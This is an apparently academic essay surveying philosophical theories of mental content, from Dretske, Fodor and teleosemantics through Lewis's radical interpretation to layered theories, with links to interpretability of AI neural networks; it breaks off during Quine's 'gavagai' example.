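# Can there be a complete theory of mental content? The case for and against, and partial theories for AI systems

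## What a theory of mental content must explain, and what would make it complete

A theory of mental content explains what mental states are about and why they are about it. It is also called a psychosemantic theory, a name that comes from a 1987 book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Beliefs, desires, fears and perceptions are about things beyond themselves. For example, a person can believe that it is raining, hope that it will rain, or see a cloud. A puddle is not about rain, even though rain made it. Philosophers want to know how a brain, which is as physical as a puddle, can have states that are about something. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, whose builders would like to know what, if anything, the networks' internal states represent. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) asks whether a theory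 of mental content could ever be complete, and whether a less complete theory might be enough for AI systems.

### The parts of a belief

Suppose Ana hears drumming on the roof and comes to believe it is raining. The content of her belief is what must be so for the belief to be true, namely that it is raining. The belief presumably also has a vehicle, the physical state that carries the content, such as a pattern of activity among her neurons. The vehicle is what has causal effects. Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that, in neural networks, the vehicle interacts with the rest of the system and carries information through it.

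Ana's neighbour, a farmer, wants it to rain because the year has been dry. His state and hers have much the same content, but hers is a belief and his is a desire. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers's examples also include intention, supposition, hope, fear and credence, or degree of belief. Someone with credence 0.25 that it will rain thinks the chance is one in four. A theory that gave the right content but could not be used to distinguish the attitudes would be poor at predicting what either neighbour will do.

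Ana also believes, even while asleep, that umbrellas keep off the rain. This belief is dispositional, which means it is usually inactive but able to become active. Her judgement when she hears the roof is occurrent, meaning active at the time. Dispositional beliefs are a problem for the idea that every belief has its own vehicle. As Chalmers points out, someone who believes a proposition p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and no brain can hold infinitely many separate vehicles.

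Some philosophers define belief without appealing to vehicles. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), representationalists hold that to believe P is to have a vehicle with the content P and the right causal powers, while dispositionalists start from how the believer is disposed to behave and think. Functionalists define mental states by their roles in a larger system. Anyone developing a theory of content may have to choose among these views before explaining what makes a belief about rain.

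Chalmers tries to avoid the further dispute over whether a thermostat or a chatbot has beliefs by proposing a broader category of generalised propositional attitudes, which need not involve a mind. For example, a thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. A mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings also counts, since it can be accurate or inaccurate without having the structure of a sentence.

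### What gives a state its content

A psychosemantic theory has two parts. The semantic part covers what the contents are, and the part Chalmers calls metasemantic covers the conditions that give a state its content. He compares this with language, where the semantic claim is that "+" means addition and the metasemantic claim is that it does so because of how a community uses the sign. Likewise, a certain neuron might represent edges, and might do so because of its causal connections with edges.

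The semantic part is less trivial than it looks, because standard views of propositions differ on which beliefs have the same content. On one view, a proposition is a structure built out of concepts. On another, it is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Since 2+2=4 and 3+5=8 are true in every possible world, the second view gives the belief that 2+2=4 and the belief that 3+5=8 the same content, while the first gives them different contents.

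On the metasemantic part, theories differ a good deal, but Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find that those in the naturalistic tradition have converged on two conditions. The information condition is that a vehicle must reliably carry information about what it represents. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, spells this out as mutual information, the amount by which the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

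I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a state in Ana's brain is active on exactly those days. The state then carries one bit of information about rain. If the state is wrong on one day in ten, active without rain as often as inactive with it, it carries about 0.53 bits. If the state is uncorrelated with rain, it carries zero bits.

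But information is too common to explain representation by itself. Ana's state also correlates with wet pavements, dark skies and late buses. And nobody thinks the rain represents Ana, even though mutual information is symmetrical, so the rain carries as much information about her brain as her brain does about the rain.

The use condition is meant to deal with this. The system's later processing or behaviour must rely on the vehicle in a way that suits its content, as when Ana's state sends her to the cupboard for an umbrella. Yetman gives the example of a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it, but he uses only the information about the streets, to find his way, so for him the map represents only the streets. If he mopped up spilled milk with the map, he would be using it without using the information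 it carries.

Use has weaknesses too. Ana fetches the umbrella because she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. Someone with the same belief who wanted to get wet would leave it behind. Behaviour constrains beliefs and desires only in combination, so a change in one can often make up for a change in the other. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use alone will yield a complete theory. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but is often compatible with several candidate contents. Many theorists now appeal to both.

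Any theory must also allow for misrepresentation. Suppose Ana hears a neighbour's sprinkler drumming on the roof and falsely believes that it is raining. If a state represented whatever caused it, her state would represent rain-or-sprinkler and she would not be mistaken. Millière and Buckner give the classic case, in which flies usually trigger a frog's neural state but bees sometimes do. On a simple causal theory, the state means fly-or-bee, so the frog is never wrong. The usual remedy is to appeal to function and say that the state represents what evolution or learning selected it to detect, even if other things also trigger it.

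How serious the problem is depends partly on what "information" means. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that the philosopher Fred Dretske treats carrying information as factive, meaning that a state can carry the information that p only if p is true. If representing that p required carrying the information that p, nobody could have a false belief. Mutual information doesn't require p to be true on every occasion, because it is an average over occasions. Ana's unreliable rain-state therefore carries its 0.53 bits even on the day of the sprinkler.

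Harding and Chalmers differ somewhat on the role of misrepresentation. Harding lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a third criterion beside information and use, though as a building block rather than part of a strict definition. Chalmers treats it as a test that a theory must pass, not as something that determines what a state represents. Chalmers's framing seems better, because knowing that a state can be wrong doesn't help us work out what it is about.

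A theory of propositional attitudes must explain the content of the vehicle and also what makes the state a belief, a wish or a supposition. A part of Ana's visual system can represent edges without Ana believing anything about edges. Harding and Yetman both set out to analyse representation below the level of the whole person, as in an edge detector or a cognitive map, and Yetman expressly leaves belief and desire aside.

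### From the physical facts to the attitudes

The philosopher David Lewis gave the whole problem its best-known form in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing yet about his mind. The task is then: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." P includes how Karl moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and the causal and counterfactual dependences among all of these. "The rest" is what Karl believes and desires, to what degree and when, expressed both in his language and in ours, together with the truth conditions of the sentences in his language.

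Lewis is asking how Karl's mind depends on P: "how do the facts determine these facts?" He imagines a mighty knower who reasons from P to Karl's mind, but only to dramatise that question. He takes for granted that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean. He adds that this would not guarantee that the mental facts can be stated in the vocabulary of physics, although he thinks they can. To get from P to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, he uses a set of constraints drawn from common sense, for example that Karl should come out as broadly rational.

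Chalmers restates the problem for machines. The task is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts are its structure, its internal numbers, its inputs and outputs, and its history. The environment matters because, on the most popular theories, content depends partly on surroundings. For example, whether a thinker's "water" thoughts concern H<sub>2</sub>O depends on what is in the local rivers. Nobody will ever have all of P for a human being, but researchers can come close to having all the computational facts about an AI system. Chalmers therefore thinks that Lewis's imaginary exercise becomes something like a real one for AI systems.

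He argues that with a complete psychosemantic theory and full knowledge of the system, one ought to be able to determine its attitudes and even log them as they occur. But he says that no existing theory is close to complete, and that it is not obvious whether a complete one is possible. He thinks it likely that there can at least be partial theories, limited to certain AI systems or certain attitudes. This is more a hunch than a conclusion, since he gives no separate argument for it, but others hold similar views. The philosopher Nicholas Shea sees no strong consensus yet on the nature of representation, and says his own preferred family of theories accounts for many, but not all, representational explanations in cognitive science.

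Chalmers also notes that a correct and exhaustive theory could still leave us unable to find out what some system believes. This could happen if the system's attitudes depended on whether a computation halts, because no general procedure can work out, for every program, whether it will ever halt.

### What "complete" can mean

A theory might be complete in several respects, and an objection to one kind of completeness may leave the others untouched.

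A complete theory might cover all systems: humans, mice, Martians, language models. Lewis built his theory from platitudes about persons, and it is unclear how far they apply to other systems. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds a complication that arises even for people. He considers a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. In one defective unit, the state doesn't play its usual role. Lewis maintains that it still stores that number, because of what it does in calculators of that model generally. Similarly, Karl might believe himself a fool partly because of how the same state works in other people. Interpreting a system therefore requires knowing what kind of system it is, and Lewis concedes that there may be no clear answer.

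Covering all attitudes is a separate achievement. Lewis considered only belief and desire, hoping that the other attitudes would turn out to be patterns of those two. Hope, for example, may be a desire combined with a middling credence. Supposition seems harder to explain this way, since Ana can suppose for the sake of argument that the day is dry without believing or wanting it to be.

A theory might handle every attitude and still not cover every content. As we have seen, perceptual and abstract contents tend to call for different conditions. First-person thoughts are also difficult. By 1983 Lewis had decided that Karl's belief that he himself is a fool is not strictly an attitude to a proposition, because Karl could think "I am a fool" while doubting that he is Karl. Lewis also restricted his project to content "in the head", which leaves out part of what everyday talk of belief conveys.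 Suppose Pierre has heard of London only under the name Londres and believes it is pretty. If the city he had heard of had been Bristol, an ordinary report of his belief would have had to mention Bristol, but on Lewis's scheme his beliefs would have been the same.

A theory of content may also be expected to give one determinate answer for each mental state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the indeterminacy defended by W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson implies that there is never a unique correct way to settle what someone means and believes. Lewis allows that several schemes of interpretation might tie for best, in which case Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. It isn't clear that this would be a failing in the theory. If the facts are indeterminate, a theory that leaves them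 indeterminate has omitted nothing, even though it won't let anyone read a single thought off a brain.

Finally, a complete theory might have to explain content without using terms that already presuppose it. Such terms are easy to use by accident. For example, Yetman first explains mutual information in terms of knowledge and uncertainty, then notices that both words refer to mental states and uses the formula in terms of entropy instead.

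A theory can meet some of these demands without meeting others. On one crude theory, a state represents whatever it correlates with. This theory presupposes no content and applies to anything from a thermostat to a person. But it cannot separate belief from desire, it does little to explain thoughts about democracy, and it gives Ana's state a dozen contents instead of one. On another view, Ana believes whatever an ideal interpreter would take her to believe. This view might cover every system, every attitude and every content that the interpreter could grasp. But the interpreter is herself a believer, so the view does not explain what belief is in physical terms.

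### Looking inside a neural network

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well. Activations are the numbers that the units compute as a particular input passes through, so they change from one sentence to the next. Chalmers therefore looks for dispositional attitudes in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations, and Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a single network may contain several kinds of vehicle. To find out what activations represent, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some feature from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, an example Millière and Buckner use. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained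 on, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. So researchers also intervene by deliberately changing the activations. They remove the information about number, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the network starts producing verbs that disagree with their subjects. The probe tests the information condition and the intervention tests the use condition. Millière and Buckner caution that passing both tests does not establish that the state can be correct or incorrect about number, because that requires a theory of what the state has the function of tracking.

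## The case that a complete theory can be given

Philosophers who hope for a full theory of content usually begin with simple creatures. If the physical facts can settle what one nerve cell in a frog represents, more facts of the same kind might settle what a person believes. In the previous section, flies usually triggered the frog's cell and bees sometimes did. Suppose there are small dark pellets instead of bees, flicked past the frog by an experimenter. The cell fires at both flies and pellets, and the frog snaps at both, but only the flies feed it. The firing might mean that there is a fly, food, a small dark moving thing, or something that is either a fly or a pellet. Whether the frog is wrong about the pellets depends on which of these the firing means.

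### Information and the disjunction problem

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that content is a matter of reliable causes, and Fred Dretske made the idea exact in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske's definition is that a state of type R indicates a condition C if and only if

P(C | R) = 1

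given certain background conditions, which he calls channel conditions. C need not cause R, since both may have a common cause, but the link can't be a coincidence. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people began to make doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, it would no longer indicate this.

Suppose that out of every 100 firings of the frog's cell, flies cause 95 and pellets cause 5. Then P(fly | firing) is 0.95, so the cell does not indicate flies, but P(fly or pellet | firing) is 1. If the cell meant whatever it indicated, it would mean fly-or-pellet, and the frog would never be wrong. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its usual name, the disjunction problem, in 1984.

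The list of alternatives includes anything that can trigger the state, not just pellets. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder 2009) gives the example of an alcohol thermometer that may have a hole in its glass. A column of 3.5 centimetres guarantees only that it is 10°C and there is no hole, or that it is 10.5°C and there is a hole of a certain size, and so on. For human vision, the list would include dreams and interference with the retina. The problem also arises when nobody has made a mistake. For example, hearing a friend talk about his childhood dog may cause someone to think of her childhood cat.

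If we relax the requirement and say that a state means whatever it correlates with best, the frog's cell would mean "nearby fly in good light", since it probably correlates better with those flies than with flies in general. That doesn't seem to be what it means. If we accept weaker correlations, the cell's meaning may again include pellets.

Dretske relied instead on the channel conditions. If the absence of pellets is one of them, then P(fly | firing) is 1 and the cell means fly. This choice is difficult to justify without already knowing what the cell means. As Ryder points out, recognising a tuba takes good light and recognising a star takes darkness, so the right conditions seem to depend on the content they are supposed to explain.

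Dretske also suggested that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things trigger it. Anything else that triggers it later is an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two objections from Fodor. First, there is no clear line between the learning period and what follows. Second, if a pellet had gone past on the last day of training, it would have triggered the state too, so the pupil could equally have learned fly-or-pellet. The teacher presumably meant the state to represent only flies, but an intention already has content, so the theory can't use it to explain content.

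Information also doesn't determine how far out in the world the content lies, which philosophers call the distality problem. Whenever a fly triggers the cell, it does so through a pattern of light and a dark spot on the retina. The spot correlates most reliably with the firing, since pellets produce it too.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, compares causal laws instead of probabilities. A state R means X if:

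1. It is a law that Xs cause R.
2. Anything else that actually causes R does so only because Xs do. Without the law linking Xs to R, the other causal links would fail too, but Xs would still cause R if the other links failed.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It isn't enough for one link to have produced the other in the past.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did so first, but their salivation doesn't mean food.

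The theory works well for some human mistakes. A fox in bad light can make someone think of a dog, but only because dogs make people think of dogs and the fox looks like one. If dogs didn't tend to cause the thought, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still cause it if foxes didn't. So the thought means dog, and the person who has it on seeing a fox is wrong.

The result is different for the frog, whose eye cannot tell flies from pellets. A change in the frog that made it blind to flies would also make it blind to pellets, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetric, so the cell means neither fly nor pellet. "Small dark moving thing" is a better candidate for its meaning. Flies trigger the cell only because they are small, dark and moving, and if flies became large and pale, small dark moving things would still trigger it. On this reading, the frog represents pellets correctly, because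 they too are small, dark and moving.

The same reasoning also implies that the cell means a spot on the retina rather than small dark things. Small dark things trigger the cell only by producing the spot, and the spot would trigger the cell even if nothing small and dark ever produced it again. For human beliefs, Fodor answers that endlessly many patterns of stimulation can lead someone to think that a tuba is present, including a report in any language she understands. He argues that such an open-ended list cannot figure in a law, whereas tubas can. But Ryder notes that this answer works only where background knowledge plays a part, and not for hard-wired perception, of which the frog's cell looks like a clear case.

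Other critics doubt that the conditions ever hold. A microelectrode could trigger almost any brain state even if dogs or flies did not, so the second condition may almost always fail. It is also unclear why foxes should cause a brain state only because dogs do, unless the state already means "dog". In that case, the dependence results from the content and cannot explain it.

### Teleosemantics

Biology seems to provide a standard by which the frog's cell could be wrong, which has so far been hard to find. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Teleosemantics uses this idea to explain misrepresentation. On the usual view, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour parts of that type. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because it didn't help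 those ancestors reproduce.

Dretske adopted a view of this kind in 1986, when he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he saw a difficulty with it. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them along the earth's magnetic field, down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone with a bar magnet can lure them up to their deaths. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured magnets that indicated oxygen-free conditions by indicating the field's direction, so Dretske thought that nothing settled which of the two was their function. He concluded for a time that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing could misrepresent it. This would rule out error in innate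 perception, and he later dropped the requirement.

Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), begins with whatever uses the representation, which she calls its consumer. One consumer of the frog cell's firing is the system that catches prey. The content is whatever the firing had to correspond to, on past occasions, for this system to help frogs survive. It had to correspond to food, because snapping at a small dark thing helped an ancestral frog only if the thing was nutritious. The firing therefore means that frog food is present, and the frog is wrong about the pellets.

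Millikan's theory doesn't require the cell to be reliable. Suppose only one firing in five led to a meal, but those meals kept the ancestral frogs alive. The cell would still mean food, although P(food | firing) would be 0.2, far below what Dretske's first definition requires.

But the frogs needed oxygen and gravity as well as food, so Millikan has to explain why the cell doesn't mean "food in the presence of oxygen". She replies that content includes only conditions that vary along with the representation, and oxygen was always there. But a meal also did the frog no good if the fly was infected or a crow was standing by, and these conditions did vary. Her critics argue that she is committed to the content "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby".

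Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), begins with the system that produces the representation. She asks which sensitivity selection favoured in the frog's visual system. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestor actually had, and no frog's eye ever responded to nutritional value as such. Ancestral eyes responded to small, dark, moving things, and this response benefited frogs because such things were food often enough. On Neander's theory, the cell therefore means something small, dark and moving. The link with food explains why the sensitivity spread, but it is not part of the content.

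The frog is then right about the pellets, but it can still make errors, contrary to what some early writers thought. A frog with a damaged thalamus will attack an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, though its visual system was never supposed to respond to them this way.

Neander also has an answer to the distality problem. In frogs, selection favoured responding to the spot on the retina only as a means of responding to the thing that cast it, not the other way round. Her rule is that content lies at the end of this chain of means, so the cell represents the thing in the world. This seems the best solution that any of these theories offers, at least for perception.

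Fodor objected to the whole approach in 1990, arguing that if all and only the small dark moving things in the pond are flies, natural selection cannot distinguish detecting flies from detecting small dark moving things. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, and a property that merely accompanies another, like the thumping of the heart, may have played no part in it. This reply is right, but it doesn't decide between Millikan and Neander, because the prey's look and its nutritional value both helped cause the selection of the frog's cell. Nicholas Agar includes both, and takes the cell to mean "small, dark, moving food". The content assigned to the cell therefore depends on the further rule that each theorist adds to the appeal to function. Plain "fly" follows only from Dretske's early account, and only if we exclude pellets in advance.

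Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called the kimu, who are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy seeing it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where there is something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state represents that there are fewer snorf this way. On Neander's theory, it represents red. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk up to it, which is easier to understand if the state represents red. The content Neander assigns also fits a frog that keeps snapping at pellets, but the content Millikan assigns better explains why frogs have such a cell in the first place. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau think the content of a frog's states may be indeterminate,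 and that this does no harm. Indeterminacy might be acceptable for frogs, but it would be harder to accept for human beliefs.

### Swampman

Suppose that particles in a swamp collide and, by coincidence, form an exact duplicate of our frog. Its cell fires in response to flies, and it snaps at them and eats them. But it has no ancestors, so selection has given its parts no functions, and on a teleological theory its cell represents nothing. Donald Davidson told a similar story about himself in 1987. His duplicate, Swampman, would talk to Davidson's friends, who would find him witty, but on a teleological theory he would have no beliefs or desires.

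Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Defenders of teleosemantics have tried to weaken this intuition with similar cases. Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle of the "gas gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so there is nothing it fails to do, even though we are tempted to call it broken. Swampman's resemblance to a thinker may mislead us in the same way. In any case, nobody should expect Swampman to have all of Davidson's thoughts. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, and if he thinks he is going home to his wife, he is wrong.

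Millikan and Neander also reply that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant, because they are offering a theory of what content really is, much as chemists discovered what water really is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not be water, even if people were inclined to call it that. Likewise, Swampman might look like a thinker without being one.

This reply is partly fair, but it depends on showing that history is what unites the real cases. It also runs into a problem with consciousness. Many philosophers think that an exact physical duplicate would have the same experiences. If Swampman has a sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that something is red, and this already looks like a state with content. Dretske responds by denying that Swampman is conscious at all, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a theory meant to explain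 what frogs' cells represent. The problem may be less serious for theorists who count learning as a form of selection, since Swampman could presumably start to acquire contents as soon as he started to learn.

### From frogs to beliefs

A complete theory has to cover beliefs and desires as well as the cells of frogs. In 1984, Papineau proposed that a desire is for whatever effect led past selection to favour it, and that the content of a belief is whatever must be true for acting on it to satisfy the desire. Suppose that someone who wants food goes to the fridge. Her desire has the function of getting her food, and going to the fridge will get her food only if there is some in it, so the belief she acts on is that there is food in the fridge.

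Papineau's theory is attractive because it explains belief and desire together. But people can want things that are bad for them or that nobody has ever wanted before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree with two carrots for horns, which did not benefit anyone's ancestors. Papineau can reply that new thoughts are built from concepts that got their content in older thoughts, but then he has to say which contents come directly from selection and which are built from others. Thoughts about unicorns, quarks and tomorrow are equally hard to explain. Unicorns never existed for selection to act on, quarks are everywhere, and no tomorrow has ever caused anything. Millikan answers that selection can favour a general mechanism for learning to recognise things, which then gives functions to new states, much as the octopus's camouflage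 system gives a purpose to a pattern that no octopus has worn before. Kim Sterelny, who favours a teleological theory for innate representations, expects "appalling difficulties" in extending it to human beliefs and desires.

### Interpretationism

Interpretationists start with beliefs and desires and ask which assignment of them makes the best sense of the whole creature. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s.

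Davidson's version relies on behaviour alone. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language can't begin with detailed information about what the speaker believes and intends, since that would assume too much of what the interpreter is trying to find out. She has to work out meanings and beliefs together. Suppose Karl assents to "Es regnet" mostly when rain is falling near him. If he is usually right about the weather, the sentence probably means that it is raining. One day he assents to it because he hears a sprinkler drumming on the roof. It is simpler to say that he made a mistake than that the sentence means rain-or-sprinkler, which would make nonsense of his other behaviour, such as asking why the garden is dry when he had said "Es regnet" an hour ago. Misrepresentation is therefore possible without any appeal to evolution,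 because an interpretation that fits the rest of his behaviour can still be the best one even if it attributes a single error to him.

David Lewis, whose version of the problem the previous section described, allows the interpreter all the physical facts about Karl. He gives six constraints on a solution:

- Charity: Karl should come out believing and desiring roughly what he ought to, given the life he has had. If he has been standing in the rain, he should usually come out believing that it is raining.
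- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If he takes an umbrella, he should have some beliefs and desires that make this sensible.
- Truthfulness: the truth conditions we give his sentences should make him and his fellow speakers generally truthful, as a matter of convention.
- Generativity: those truth conditions should follow from reasonably simple rules, not from an endless list of sentences.
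- Manifestation: Karl's beliefs, as he would express them, should normally show in what he is disposed to say. Lewis suspects that there should be a matching principle for desires, but finds it difficult to state.
- The triangle principle: his beliefs and desires should come out the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis prefers to apply charity and rationalization first, to get from Karl's behaviour and the evidence he has met with to his beliefs and desires, expressed in our words. Truthfulness and generativity then give the meanings of Karl's sentences. Finally, we use those meanings and the triangle principle to work out how Karl would express his beliefs in his own words. Lewis's first step doesn't require a language, whereas Davidson's interpreter has to start from sentences and so can't begin to interpret a frog.

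Lewis's method makes less use of what is inside Karl than one might expect, since charity and rationalization draw mainly on what he does and what has happened to him. Karl's inner states matter more in the 1983 postscript, where Lewis treats mental states as inner states with characteristic causal roles and allows that a state may fail to play its role so long as such failures are exceptional. A completely paralysed man could then want a drink of water, because he is in a state that usually makes people reach for one. Davidson's interpreter would have no evidence of that desire. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker considers Lewis's strategy the most explicit and best developed internalist one he knows of. An internalist strategy starts from what is inside the thinker rather than from the thinker's links to the world.

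Unlike teleosemantics, interpretationism can in principle cover a belief about democracy as easily as one about rain. But it does poorly with the frog, whose behaviour fits more than one interpretation. The frog may want food and take what is in front of it to be food, or it may want to swallow small dark moving things and take what is in front of it to be one of those. Either would give it a good reason to snap. A similar problem arises for people, and Quine and Kripke developed it into general arguments that behaviour and dispositions do not determine meaning.

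### Layered theories

In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers (2021) recalls that work on theories of mental content flourished in the 1980s and almost stopped in the mid-1990s. He thinks this happened because nobody could extend any one theory to all contents. Theories that worked for perception failed for abstract concepts. Those based on interpretation or inference didn't narrow down the contents enough, since one can swap the contents of many representations without changing any of the reasoning. Progress resumed when philosophers began to use one theory for perception and another for thought. Neander's book, which covers only perception, supplied a first layer for this approach.

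J. R. G. Williams adds a second layer in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). As Chalmers describes it, he accepts Neander's account of perception and builds an interpretationist theory of belief and desire on top of it. This gives interpretationism a fixed starting point that it lacked on its own. When Ana hears drumming on her roof, Neander's theory assigns her auditory state a content, such as a drumming noise overhead. The best interpretation must then make her rational given that evidence. Interpreting her as believing that it is raining does this. Interpreting her as believing that the harbour is full of boats might fit her later movements, if we changed the desires we attribute to her enough, but that belief would be an absurd response to what she hears.

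Chalmers calls this perhaps the most ambitious and comprehensive attempt so far, and it looks like the best candidate for a complete theory in physical terms. But it has to explain what makes a response rational without relying on the contents it is meant to settle. It also needs Neander to be right about perception. If Millikan is right instead, the frog, and presumably Ana, starts from different contents. And it isn't obvious how far perceptual contents can fix the content of thoughts that are far from perception.

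Adam Pautz and Angela Mendelovici have developed other layered theories, in which conscious experience supplies the first layer. Pautz then uses interpretation to explain the content of thought, while Mendelovici says that a thought's content depends on how the thinker could spell it out in simpler contents. Neither explains the first layer in physical terms, so their theories might cover every human thought without solving the original puzzle of how a physical thing can be about something.

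Chalmers's own second layer consists of inferences. The easiest case is "and". Someone who infers "P and Q" from P and Q, and infers each of them from "P and Q", has a symbol for conjunction. Most concepts don't have such neat rules, but people can still judge whether a concept applies in a particular case. Suppose Ana hears a sprinkler and concludes that it is raining, and a light rain that she can't hear has just begun. Her belief is justified and true, but most philosophers would say that she doesn't know it is raining. On Chalmers's view, dispositions to make such judgements fix the content of the concept of knowledge.

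He makes this more precise with intensions. A concept's intension specifies what the concept applies to in every possible scenario, described in more basic concepts. Suppose some of the inferences a subject makes with a concept are constitutive of it, such as the inference from "Ana knows that it is raining" to "it is raining". The concept then has the intension on which those inferences do not lead from truth to falsehood in any scenario. If several intensions meet this condition, the content is indeterminate between them.

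Some constitutive inferences have exceptions. A justified, true belief counts as knowledge by default, but not if it rests on a falsehood, as Ana's does. Chalmers looks for the intension that makes such an inference correct in as many scenarios as possible, and gives priority to inferences that override others. This requires a measure of how many scenarios of each kind there are, which he does not provide.

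Chalmers says the most serious gap in his account is that it does not settle which inferences are constitutive. The inference from "bachelor" to "untidy" should not count, even if someone always makes it. He would like to include only inferences that are justified a priori, without evidence from experience. But whether an inference is justified seems to depend on the contents involved, which would make the account circular. He considers psychological substitutes, such as whether the thinker finds the inference compelling without basing it on anything else, or would never give it up. He admits that each is imperfect and leaves the choice open. The account also assumes that we can already recognise judgements and inferences, so it does little to explain what makes a state a belief instead of a desire. Chalmers intends it only as a sufficient condition, for people who have fully mastered a concept.

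The first layer is even less settled. In his 2025 paper, Chalmers describes the theory as one that gives the central role to something like information in perception and to inference in thought. In the 2021 lecture, he treats a causal or teleological account of perception, such as Neander's, as just one option. He doubts that any such account will succeed completely, and prefers to ground many basic concepts in acquaintance, a direct awareness of things like colours and one's own experiences. He suspects that acquaintance can't be explained in physical terms, and is content with a partial reduction that takes it as given. So his theory could be complete in the sense of covering all human concepts, but it probably wouldn't let anyone derive Karl's thoughts from the physical facts about him.

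At least one person has tried to turn a theory of this kind into a computer program. June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI aims to define an ethical goal for AI systems in terms of what human brains believe and value, so it needs a procedure for identifying those beliefs and values. According to *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the procedure assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including its adult human brains. The first of its two stages looks for the structure of a brain's mental states by selecting a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes step for step and gives the most compressed description of its behaviour. The algorithm describes the brain in terms of credences and preferences instead of bare causal states.

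This is close to Lewis's problem of Karl. Writing the procedure as code requires an exact statement of what counts as a good interpretation, which Lewis's constraints leave vague. The code doesn't show that this statement is correct, and with those assumptions nobody can run the procedure on a real brain to see whether it gives sensible answers. A later summary, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, describes the details as an initial prototype. Ku also thinks the simplest systems with content refer only to their own sensory states. The frog's cell would then be about something like the spot on the frog's retina, which is the answer Neander designed her rule to exclude.

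## Whether the physical facts settle one content rather than many

The theories described so far disagree about the frog's cell, but most of them assign it some definite content. Several arguments from the second half of the twentieth century suggest that no definite content can be assigned, because all the physical facts about a thinker fit many incompatible assignments equally well. Quine and Davidson defended this indeterminacy. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quine thought that there was no determinate meaning to find, rather than that meanings are hard to find out. If he was right, even Lewis's mighty knower could not give a single correct account of what Karl believes.

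### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests her guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl. But a second linguist translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part", which is any part, such as an ear or a foot, that is still attached to its rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit there is an undetached rabbit part, so the speaker's answers support both translations. They also support "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life.

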